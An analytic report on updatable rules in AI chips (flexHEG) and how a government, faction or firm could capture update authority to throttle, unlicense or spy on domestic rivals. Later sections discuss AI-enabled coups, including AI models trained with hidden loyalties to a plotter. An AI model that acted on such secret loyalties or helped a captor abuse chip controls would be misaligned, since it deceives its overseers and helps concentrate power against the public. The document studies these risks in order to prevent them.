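# Who controls the rules on AI chips: domestic capture of update authority and how to prevent it

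## What are updatable rules on AI chips, and who could change them?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in modern AI models. The best-known ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. To train a leading model, a developer links thousands of these chips in a data center and runs them for weeks or months. Serving the finished model to customers also requires chips for as long as people use it. A company that loses its supply of chips may be unable to compete even if it keeps its staff, data and ideas.

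Chips are therefore a convenient place to put a control. Frontier AI work needs a great many accelerators, and very few companies supply them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Inspectors can also count chips and track shipments, which they can't do with algorithms or copied files. The United States already controls chips at the point of export. US law gives the Commerce Department broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This control mostly ends once a chip has shipped.

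A governed chip has a built-in mechanism that can check or restrict how its owner uses it, meant to preserve some control after the sale. The rules it enforces at a given moment, such as a limit on the size of a training run, are its ruleset. If the ruleset is updatable, somebody can replace it later by sending out a new version with a cryptographic signature that the chip recognizes. Update authority is the power to issue these signed changes, which can affect chips in data centers whose owners bought them years earlier under different rules. Capture is the use of that authority by an administration, a faction or a firm for its own advantage instead of the purpose for which it was granted.

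No chips with updatable rulesets of this kind are known to be in general use. So far there is only a detailed design, some weaker tools that report where chips are, and legislation that had not become law as of early December 2026.

### The flexHEG design

The design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed in 2025 in a three-part series for ARIA, a British government research funder. They intended it mainly for international agreements. Two states that agree to limit AI development need a way to check each other, but neither will open its models to the other's inspectors. FlexHEG would let a developer prove that its chips had followed agreed rules without revealing what they had computed. Petrie and Aarne note that domestic regulators may not need anything so elaborate, since a trusted intermediary such as a cloud provider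 could verify how its customers use the hardware. That is a fair reason to doubt that any government would build flexHEG for domestic use alone. But chips built to satisfy a treaty would still sit in domestic data centers, and the mechanism would work the same way there.

The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small secure computer attached to the AI chip, monitors what the chip does, checks it against the ruleset and verifies any update. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor as a physical barrier against tampering. For some purposes, the enclosure only needs to show signs of interference, so that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For guarantees about future use, it must also respond to an attack by permanently disabling the AI chip before the attacker can access the secret keys or bypass the rules.

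In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path that carries data to and from the accelerator, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the accelerator reports about itself. One way to build this would be to modify the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to its neighbors in the cluster.

Three other features affect who ends up in control. Secure boot, which some existing devices have, lets a device run only firmware (the low-level code that operates the hardware) that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection makes a device reject any firmware whose version number is at or below a value held in secure memory, so an owner can't go back to an older, more permissive version. Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, software or workload that the chip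 signs and outsiders can check against its key.

All of these protections are designed to restrain the chip's owner, who could otherwise escape the rules by reinstalling an older version or drilling out the guarantee processor. But they also restrain an owner whose chips have received an abusive update. Rollback protection keeps the abusive version in place until someone with valid keys signs a newer one, and a tamper-responsive enclosure destroys the hardware if the owner tries to get around the rules by force.

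How soon updatable rules on AI chips could exist depends on how complete and secure the mechanism must be. Building it into the accelerator gives the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. If work began in December 2026, that would happen between 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts would be quicker, and firmware and software changes would be quickest. One relatively simple option they mention is modified firmware for existing accelerators that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep operating. A crude version, in which one body switches chips on and off, could therefore arrive years before a careful version with auditable hardware and several independent signers. For capture, that order of events is probably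 a greater concern than the finished design.

### One update, from draft to expiry

Suppose a country requires governed chips in its large data centers. The ruleset blocks any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless the developer has filed the results of a safety test. An agency now wants to lower the limit to 10²⁵.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it reaches 10²⁵ in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in about 116. If a new rule lowered the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, a three-month run on that cluster that previously needed no filing would stop before the end of its second week. Whoever drafts the rule chooses the limit, the definition of a single run, the exemptions and the date the change takes effect, which might fall in the middle of a particular company's run. Rules can also concern things other than the amount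 of computation. FlexHEG calls for a guarantee processor that can execute general-purpose logic, so that it can support many kinds of guarantee, and a rule could then in principle depend on anything the processor can observe.

The draft is inert until someone signs it. Under flexHEG, a chip accepts an update if and only if a sufficient number of stakeholders, specified beforehand, have authorized it. Each of them can sign or refuse, and a refusal may be as self-interested as a signature. There is also an earlier and less visible choice, made by whoever wrote the list of signers into the chip. Petrie and Aarne allow for different kinds of updates to need approval from different stakeholders, and in that case somebody has to decide which kind a given change is. They also say that an update could potentially modify the rules for accepting future updates. For capture this is perhaps the most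 important sentence in the design, since a group that gathers enough signatures once could use them to rewrite the list of signers and never need the others again. (Whether the signing power can be divided so as to prevent this is a large question of its own.)

When the signed file reaches the data center, the guarantee processor checks the signatures and, if it has rollback protection, the version number. If these are valid, it installs the new ruleset. It cannot check why the signers signed or whether they had the legal right to. The issuer can still choose when to publish the file and whether to send it to every operator on the same day, and an operator can delay installing it for a while.

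FlexHEG leaves people the least discretion in enforcement. The guarantee processors on the chips in a run communicate over authenticated links, add up the operations and stop the run if it passes the limit without the required filing. Petrie and Aarne want these checks automated, partly for speed and partly so that no human auditor has to see the details of a model. Some decisions still require human judgment. Checks sometimes misfire, and although they ask for false positives to be rare, somebody has to decide whether a halted cluster has broken a rule or malfunctioned, and how quickly to answer. A week's delay costs the operator of 10,000 chips a great deal even if the run is then allowed to resume. An official must also decide whether the filed safety test is adequate.

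The last stage is expiry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes a limited update lifetime, after which a ruleset lapses and the chip needs a new or extended one. The limit is meant to keep every chip up to date, and it depends on accurate timekeeping inside the device, which is also in the specification. If a ruleset expires in, say, ninety days, a signer whose consent is necessary can do harm by delaying, whereas under a permanent ruleset a signer who wanted to do harm would have to issue something publicly, with other signers' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie discuss extending lifetimes when the approvers disagree, and falling back on a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computation that no expiry can remove. Without some such measure, the chips restrict themselves when the ruleset expires, and there is no signed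 order that a court or newspaper could cite.

### Verifying, rule-making and licensing

"Control of chips" covers three powers, some much more dangerous than others. Aarne and Petrie draw roughly this distinction in their discussion of international agreements, separating agreements based on verification, agreements based on rulesets, and discretionary enforcement that could supplement either.

Verifying use means learning where a chip is, who owns it, what software it runs, and perhaps how large a job it took part in. The chip keeps working whatever the answers are. The information could help a government learn which laboratories are building up capacity, or help a company learn whether a competitor is. To act on it, whoever holds the information needs some other power, such as the ability to ban exports, sue or refuse to sell.

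A change to the general ruleset normally changes what all chips can do. A tighter limit on training therefore binds the signer's friends as well as its enemies, unless the drafter chooses a threshold or exemption that singles out one group. Engineers and judges can also read the rule. Both the rule's breadth and its readability restrain the signer, though imperfectly.

The power to grant or refuse operating licenses applies to one device at a time. An operating license is a signed, time-limited permission without which a particular chip stops working or runs under restrictions. Whoever holds this power can target an opponent without writing a general rule, by not renewing the opponent's licenses and giving a technical reason or no reason at all. Of the three powers, this one looks the easiest to abuse and the hardest for outsiders to notice. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger between states.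 They consider having rival blocs build the protective hardware for each other's chips, and conclude that this could work for the enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, because deliberate flaws in the operating license mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

In practice, these powers can overlap. Petrie and Aarne describe an arrangement in which a chip gets its next license only after auditors receive evidence that it kept to its guarantees. Whoever judges that evidence effectively controls licensing, a power the verifier would otherwise lack.

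### Where things stood in December 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is an example of the verifying kind. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, outside the United States. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The company will also keep checking customer sites after delivery.

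The requirement comes from Nvidia, which is trying to satisfy Congress. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties for providers that don't comply. The published descriptions of Fleet Intelligence don't include shutting chips down. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia declared in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in.

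Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual proposal for verifying a chip's location without relying on its owner's word. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the server sent its signal shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Real networks are slower, so the chip may be much closer than that limit, but it can't be farther away. The method reveals the chip's rough distance from the server without accessing the data on the chip.

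Legislation may soon demand something similar for all advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its sponsors then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to include it, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. The final package had not yet been released, and Congress had not yet passed it.

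*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June, shows how much such a statute leaves to one official, the Secretary of Commerce. The final wording may differ in places, though Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The Secretary can choose on-site audits, attestations by reliable companies, signal-based location checks or any other method that meets this requirement, and the choice may vary by region "and by party". The Secretary can also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, add countries to the list of forbidden destinations, and waive the requirements after consulting three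 other departments and giving Congress thirty days' notice. Annual assessments of possible "enhanced" mechanisms start two years in, and the Secretary may then make those mechanisms compulsory.

Under two limiting clauses, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to apply the section's requirements to chips inside the United States. The limit on domestic chips is solid in practice, because the main duties concern exports and chips already abroad. The limit on disabling mechanisms is weaker, because the clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring them, and the later assessments must look at ways to prevent unauthorized use as well as diversion. A Secretary could therefore argue that the section allows such a requirement, but the argument would probably be poor, because Congress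 plainly steered away from these mechanisms.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, co-sponsored the Act and reads it narrowly. According to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the system would show where processors are but could not deactivate diverted ones. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster originally planned both to track chips and to stop those not properly licensed under export controls from booting up. Only the tracking survived in the Act, and he intends to bring back the boot restriction in 2027. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that his plan would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and that each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect.

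That would put the licensing power into statute if it passed, but it is still only an announced intention. Foster's reasons concern smuggling to China, and his 2025 version tied the license to export controls. Neither account of the new version makes clear whether it would also cover chips in American data centers. Tracking, at least, apparently poses no great engineering obstacle, though in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's people told him in private that of course they could do it, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

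### Who might capture it

This report is about power inside a country. Most of the debate over chip controls has been about China, and most of the flexHEG literature treats states as the parties that might cheat or bully one another. A citizen, a small laboratory or an opposition party can learn little from either about what happens when people in their own country sign the rules.

An administration would have the simplest route to capturing update authority. If the law gives that authority to a department, the administration appoints the department's head and can give them instructions. The Chip Security Act is directed abroad, but it shows how much power one official could hold. Under it, a single cabinet secretary picks the mechanism, may treat different parties differently, and decides when to waive the rules. A domestic statute on the same pattern would give an official similar powers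 over American companies.

A faction within the state is a part of it that acts against the government or without its approval, such as a security service, a group of officials with access to the keys, or the remnants of an administration that lost an election and did not hand everything over. The law may give a faction no authority over the rules, but the guarantee processor checks only whether a signature is valid, not whether the signer had the right to make it. A faction with the keys could therefore change the rules without legal authority.

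A firm may already have a signing key, which the other two would have to acquire. On a device with secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware, and if only it can do so, it can replace the code that checks everyone else's signatures. Its motives would be commercial, such as favoring its own cloud service or its best customers, and it could act through product decisions that need no public justification. Nvidia, for example, decided on its own which customers must run Fleet Intelligence. That decision was aimed at smuggling and may well be sensible, but no legislature or court had to approve it. An administration without its own key could also pressure a firm that has one, since the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips the firm may sell abroad.

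## How could control of updates be used against a domestic rival?

Someone who captured update authority could use it against a rival developer by withholding operating licenses, writing a rule that burdens mostly the rival, exempting someone else from a rule, letting the ruleset expire, or demanding attestations that reveal the rival's work. All of these are hypothetical for AI chips. Some would require many people to cooperate, while others would require only one person's inaction, and they would leave very different evidence.

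### Withholding licenses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early version of the operating license as a way to enforce export controls. A regulator would periodically renew a license stored on the chip, and the chip's producer would administer the system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes a scheme from the research institute RAND that would leave an unlicensed chip with 1% of its normal performance, making a training cluster of such chips practically useless.

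A chip that needs a license can be shut off if enough people withhold their signatures, and how many is enough depends on the design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that several independent bodies would have to approve before a chip could run. That makes it harder for one careless body to permit something dangerous, but it also gives each body a veto over the owner. For licenses between states, Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that any one state's signature would be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped working. A country that adopts licensing mainly for safety will be tempted to require several approvals, which makes capture more dangerous because controlling any one body is enough to block a rival.

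The victim sees an expiry date approaching while its application is still pending. The office can blame a backlog, a missing audit document or an inquiry into smuggled chips. Aarne and Petrie give a sound reason for refusing some licenses, which is to disable missing chips, so an official could claim that part of the rival's fleet is unaccounted for and ask for an inventory first. An outsider would find it hard to tell deliberate delay from diligence.

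Suppose a developer has 100,000 governed chips on 90-day licenses, with expiry dates spread evenly. If renewals stop, it loses about 1,111 chips a day (100,000 ÷ 90), a third of the fleet in 30 days and all of it in 90.

Suppose the captor leaves the licenses alone but slows every chip by 20%. Most proposals so far have been for on/off controls, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that many threats don't call for a full shutdown and proposes hardware that could slow AI work by degrees. The table's unit of work is what the full fleet does in one day at full speed.

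| Days since the pressure began | Chips working if renewals stop | Work done if renewals stop | Work done under a 20% throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88,889 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 66,667 | 25 | 24 |
| 60 | 33,333 | 40 | 48 |
| 90 | 0 | 45 | 72 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 45 | 90 |

If renewals stop on the first day of a training run that needs the whole fleet for 90 days, the run never finishes, because the chips complete only half the work before the last license expires. Under the throttle, the run finishes 22.5 days late, after 112.5 days (90 ÷ 0.8). For the first 36 days, though, the throttle sets the developer back more than the stopped renewals do. A run with 30 days left when either measure begins would end about eight days late.

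The stopped-renewals column is favorable to the developer because it assumes that the remaining chips stay fully useful. AI chips often sit eight to a server. If expiry dates fell at random across such servers, only about 39% would still have all eight chips working after ten days. A careful operator would get the dates grouped by server and would then lose about 1% of its servers a day.

A captor could also idle chips without refusing any renewals, by issuing them late. If licenses last 90 days, owners can't apply early, and each renewal arrives ten days after the old license expires, a tenth of the fleet will be idle on average.

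Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, found that a leading model keeps the top place for a median of about seven weeks, or 49 days. If a late training run meant an equally late release, and competitors kept to their schedules, a developer due for a typical period in the lead would lose nearly half of it to a 22.5-day delay, and all of it under a 35% throttle. The comparison is loose because release dates also depend on testing and on work after the main training run. It also leaves open whether losing the lead for a few weeks would decide anything.

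The rival's engineers would notice a 20% slowdown almost at once, since they watch the speed of a large run closely. Finding the cause could take longer, because a uniform slowdown might also come from a firmware bug or a power limit. If the throttle applied only to the rival's devices, the engineers would need to compare them with somebody else's chips to be sure.

### A rule that happens to fit one firm

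A new ruleset needs the approval of every required signer, goes to every chip, and can be read by anyone with the skill. Using one against a rival would therefore be slow, but it would look like ordinary regulation. Aarne and Petrie warn that, among states, a bloc with enough votes could pass a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either over a political disagreement or to force a leading state to share its technology.

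Firms in the same country also use different AI chips. Google trains models on processors of its own design, while many others depend on Nvidia. A rule could require a security feature that only one supplier's chips have, which would put firms using other chips in breach.

An update could also target a rival's model design, which would be less obvious. A mixture-of-experts model activates only part of its network for each input, and Ansari notes that it is unsettled which computation should count toward a limit for such models. If a rival's model uses an eighth of its network at a time and takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, counting the whole network as active would raise the figure to 3.2 × 10²⁶ and put the run well above a limit of 10²⁶. Either way of counting can sound reasonable, and the choice might take up one line in a technical annex.

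Rules on cluster size could be used similarly. Ansari describes proposals to restrict fast connections between chips outside an approved group, and a growing concern that developers could train models across scattered sites over ordinary internet links, making large runs harder to detect. Requiring every large run to stay at one site would address that legitimate concern, but it would mostly burden a developer that had assembled its computing power from several small data centers.

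The timing of an update can also favor one firm. A lower training limit signed the week after the leading developer finishes its model restricts only the developers still trying to catch up.

Even an honest regulator can't avoid uneven rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee processor can't detect what people do with the result of a computation. If someone uses the chips to look for flaws in a computer system, the hardware can't determine whether they mean to repair the flaws or exploit them. The rules therefore have to refer to technical features, and nearly any technical feature is more common at some companies than at others, so an uneven burden is weak evidence of capture. A targeted company can still show the text of the rules to a judge, a journalist or a rival expert.

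### Exempting a favorite

A captor can also relax the rules for a rival's competitor and leave the rival's chips alone. One rule that Petrie and colleagues list would require a valid license for computations with particular properties, such as those above a certain size. A captor could grant these licenses to one developer in a day and to others after months of questions, citing the favored developer's safety record or urgent defense work. Sometimes the faster approval would be right, since a laboratory that tests its models thoroughly arguably deserves it.

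Covert abuse is more worrying than open abuse. In flexHEG, signers can extend the lifetime of the current ruleset when they can't agree on a new one. Aarne and Petrie describe how, after everyone agrees on a stricter ruleset, one signer or a small group could secretly extend the old, looser one for its own data centers. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. If an extension needs only one signature, which is the simplest design Aarne and Petrie consider, one official could do this for a friendly company.

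Rivals would notice only that a competitor was making surprisingly fast progress, because their own chips would behave exactly as the rules require. Operators could be required to prove which version their chips run, but a dishonest one could claim that some chips were lost in transit and couldn't report. In a cruder variant that needs no extra signature, a favored operator delays installing a stricter update until everyone else has installed it, and inspectors ignore the delay.

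### Letting the ruleset lapse

Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about three months for each ruleset, and perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly. Each update specifies its ruleset's lifetime, so whoever drafts it also sets the deadline for the next update. If that date passes without an update or an extension, the chips lock down.

Letting the ruleset expire is much less selective than refusing licenses. In the example above, refusing renewals shut down 1,111 chips a day, but an expired ruleset would stop all 100,000 at once, along with everyone else's chips, including those of the captor's allies. It is therefore more useful as a threat than in practice. Aarne and Petrie warn that signers could use such a threat to extract excessive concessions. Within a country, they might demand a dropped lawsuit, a board seat or access to a model in return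 for a signature.

A lockdown doesn't hurt everyone equally. A large company with older ungoverned chips, data centers abroad or plenty of cash could wait for weeks, while a startup that sells access to a single model would lose its income on the first day. In the worst case that Aarne and Petrie describe, a signer secretly finds a way around the mechanism on its own chips, then refuses to sign so that everyone else's chips stop working.

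When a ruleset lapses, the victims and everyone else know what has happened and when, which makes a lapse politically damaging. The captor's best excuse is that it needs more time to study the next ruleset and that running on outdated rules would be unsafe. Aarne and Petrie discuss a principled argument for withholding an update, which a captor could make without believing it. Perhaps frontier AI development should go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders, in which case a veto over the whole industry is desirable. They think this would be more practical if the veto applied only to research and development, and chips in ordinary service kept working under a baseline ruleset.

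### Demanding attestations

The captor could use attestation against a rival without a new ruleset, simply by demanding reports from the rival's chips. Those reports might reveal how much computation the rival uses. Sastry and colleagues note that leading AI companies increasingly conceal this and other details of how they build their main models, some of which only a few employees know. They warn that computation figures could show a competitor how much it would have to invest to match a model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also expect companies to worry about their trade secrets and call for limits on how third parties get and use the information.

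FlexHEG would protect secrets by proving general claims, such as that a training run used fewer than X operations, without giving the exact number. This protection is much weaker if the authority can choose X and ask more than once. If a run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and six answers are enough to fix the number to within about 10%. A design would need to limit the number of questions as well as the detail of each answer.

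The other protection, which Aarne and Petrie stress, is that the user would always know what it was verifying and could decline an illegal demand. But this only helps if the user can decline without serious consequences. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to attest securely to their location in order to function. That would reveal little about a large data center, whose address is rarely secret. But if a later ruleset also required chips to attest to their workloads in order to function, a developer would have to choose between disclosing its work and losing the use of its chips.

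This is probably the easiest of the five forms of misuse to present as a safety measure, because attestation exists to check what chips do. The victim sees the demand, but if an official passes the answer to a competitor, the victim may never find out.

### What each captor would need

An administration with legal authority over the chips would need orders that are lawful, or that its officials are willing to treat as lawful. Delaying licenses suits it best, because a minister can request "additional review" of one company and the staff can follow their normal procedures. The weakness is that orders leave records and officials may talk. Changing the ruleset is harder if some signers are outside the administration's control.

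A faction would need only a few insiders, either enough key holders to make a valid signature or one person in the licensing office. But it would probably have little time, because it couldn't defend its acts in public and the legitimate signers could issue a correction if they still had their keys. In the example, if a faction stopped all renewals for a week and every license was then restored, about 7,800 chips would be dark by the last day, but the fleet would lose only about a quarter of a day of work. A faction would do more damage by issuing a new ruleset that halted everything at once, or by quietly collecting attestations and extending an ally's old ruleset.

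A chip vendor might need only its own key to act against a rival. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center GPU, already has secure boot, with keys fused in at the factory. Secure boot doesn't give Nvidia update authority over a ruleset, and an owner who distrusts a new firmware version can decline to install it. Compulsory expiry would remove that option. If the vendor also administered the licenses, as in the sketch by Sastry and colleagues, it could delay a renewal even after the regulator had approved it.

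A chip vendor writes its own terms of service, and it could include some that its competitors find hard to meet. Several authors still regard some vendor control as a benefit. Sastry and colleagues mention that chip producers could enforce their terms automatically, and O'Gara and colleagues give the example of customers who break Nvidia's terms by buying cheap gaming chips and linking them together to train AI.

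A cloud provider wouldn't need governed chips to cut off a rival. Ansari classes the denial of cloud access as deployable now, and providers already suspend accounts routinely. This works only against developers who rent their computing power. *The Closing Window* recommends restricting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers to remote cloud access, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centers that governments can track. That may well help with tracking, but it would leave more small developers dependent on cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

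### What compute-governance authors have warned about

Researchers who favor governing AI through chips recognized much of this danger early. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom then worked at OpenAI, wrote in February 2024 that compute governance could infringe on civil liberties, help the powerful keep their power and entrench authoritarian regimes. They expected that powerful actors, including corporations, might try to use the state's new control for their own ends. They called remote enforcement through chips highly speculative and thought it might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. They also noted that dividing control among several parties prevents anyone from acting alone but could give "enormous power" to everyone with a veto.

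Ansari repeated the warning in April 2026 and made it more specific. He worries that established AI companies could capture the regulator, that the controls could stifle university and open-source research, and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. He also reads Sastry and colleagues as warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as a chip registry. But he spends only a paragraph on this, and his main objection to remote shutdown is that it would give chip-producing states leverage over others.

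His ratings offer some reassurance about the domestic case. He judges that hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research, and that they suit domestic regulation poorly because a government can already use cloud providers' records, identity checks on customers and conditions on cloud access. This is less reassuring if the government wants leverage over particular companies rather than just regulation, or if it already has chips with these features because of a treaty.

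O'Gara and colleagues trust government more. They want public oversight of large-scale computing because they think government bodies are more likely to pursue safety without the influence of commercial incentives. That is plausible as a general tendency when the alternative is companies racing to release products. But that tendency gives no protection once an administration has political reasons to favor one company, or a company has won over the regulator.

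Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse" and say that good design could greatly reduce it. Their most important safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no state could easily use the rules for its own political goals. This safeguard doesn't carry over to a purely national system, where the signers may all owe their jobs to the same government. They also suggest configuring the chips for verification only, with no power to enforce anything. This would remove four of the five forms of misuse described above, but a captor could still exploit the attestations through threats unrelated to chips.

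Sastry and colleagues address the domestic case more directly. They want safeguards written into statute where possible, with limits on the controls a regulator may impose, the information it may request and the companies it may cover. They also propose public notice and comment on new rules, whistleblower protections, internal inspectors general and judicial review. These measures would work best against a skewed rule, because everyone can read its text. They could also help with a refused license if the law set a deadline for decisions. They would probably miss a secret extension for a favored company unless an insider reported it, because those harmed wouldn't know about it.

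## How much domestic power would control of chip rules give?

Slowing a rival's chips would hurt its finances and perhaps its place in the market. It is much less obvious that the same power could help anyone take over a country, or stay in charge after losing an election. The argument that advanced AI could decide such a struggle comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. They mention restrictions on competitors only in passing, so applying their argument to update authority takes extra steps.

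### The argument about coups

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson separates military coups, in which officers seize power with troops, from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office one by one. His example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which he says was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was authoritarian by 2020. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but Davidson thinks these countries have recently looked less safe from executive coups.

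Coup plotters have always needed other people. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, says a military coup succeeds when each unit believes the others already support it, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest does nothing. But the plotters must then govern, which is hard if the population won't cooperate. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back.

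Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone (singular loyalties). The head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that an army or government then adopts, and those systems could pass the loyalties on to their successors (secret loyalties). Or a few people could keep for themselves AI that surpasses top human experts in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy (exclusive access). All three require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and the first two also require an army or government to have handed real work over to AI.

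Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that a plot would be harder if AI systems had loyalties as varied as people's. Davidson replied that it might be enough if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A more basic doubt is whether being much better at strategy or hacking would let a small group rule millions of unwilling people, whose institutions may also have AI. Forethought partly concedes this, saying that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over because others could keep it in check. Much therefore depends on whether someone can stop others from keeping up, which chip rules could affect.

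### What chip rules would add

Control of chip rules would do almost nothing to make AI systems loyal to a leader. A guarantee processor can count operations and check signatures, but it can't determine whom a model obeys. A ruleset could restrict government chips to models with an approved signature, and an administration might use this to get rid of a model that refuses some orders. But it can already choose its software through ordinary procurement.

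Control of the chip rules would not help much with secret loyalties in AI models either, and honest use of the chips would make those loyalties harder to hide. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's training data, its code and the history of changes to that code. Attestation could let them confirm that the model came from the data and code its developer declared. Someone who captured the rules could weaken this check by exempting a friendly developer. Forethought also expects auditors with much weaker AI to miss things, so whoever controlled the rules could hold back outside laboratories whose AI might be good enough to find the hidden loyalty.

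Control of chip rules would help a captor most by giving it exclusive access to advanced AI. Forethought expects power to concentrate both between AI projects and within them. Within a project, a chief executive might demand unrestricted use of the best model, but control of chip rules wouldn't help with that. Between projects, the leader could extend a temporary advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. Whoever held update authority could use it to restrict or sabotage competitors. Forethought also warns that a government that merged all frontier development into one project could gain a lead of many years. A government that controlled operating licenses could get much of the same result without a merger law, by licensing one project generously and the others late.

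Holding rivals back does not give the captor a strong AI of its own, though. An administration that throttled every laboratory would gain little unless one of them worked for it. The leading companies are also closely matched. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general capabilities index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, while Fable was ahead on software engineering. Slowing only one of these companies would leave the other in the lead. To give a favorite exclusive access, a captor would have to hold back every serious competitor at once, which is harder to disguise as a backlog.

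Laboratories also restrict access to their models voluntarily. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its staff, a small set of customers and partners doing defensive work. A group that captured the chip rules and was allied with such a laboratory could rely on it to keep the best model from the public, but would need the rules to stop other laboratories from building an equal one.

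Chip rules could also serve a coup more directly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a plotter hacks an army's AI systems, disabling some and taking over others. If the army or the ministries ran their planning and analysis on governed chips in data centers, someone with update authority could disable those systems without hacking, by letting the chips' licenses expire. That would impose the inaction that Davidson describes in the other 90%. It wouldn't stop a drone with its own small processor. A prudent government would also exempt its military chips from expiry, though that only helps if the plotter doesn't control the exemptions.

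### How quickly governed chips would displace the rest

All of this assumes that rivals depend on governed chips. Suppose the stock of AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, every new chip is governed from some day onward, and nobody scraps old chips. After t years the whole stock is gᵗ times as large while the ungoverned part hasn't changed, so the ungoverned share is g⁻ᵗ. With g = 2.5, it is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

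Some new chips will escape the rules. If only a fraction c of new computing power is governed, the ungoverned share becomes 1 − c(1 − g⁻ᵗ). This share never falls below 1 − c, so with 90% compliance at least a tenth of all computing power would remain ungoverned.

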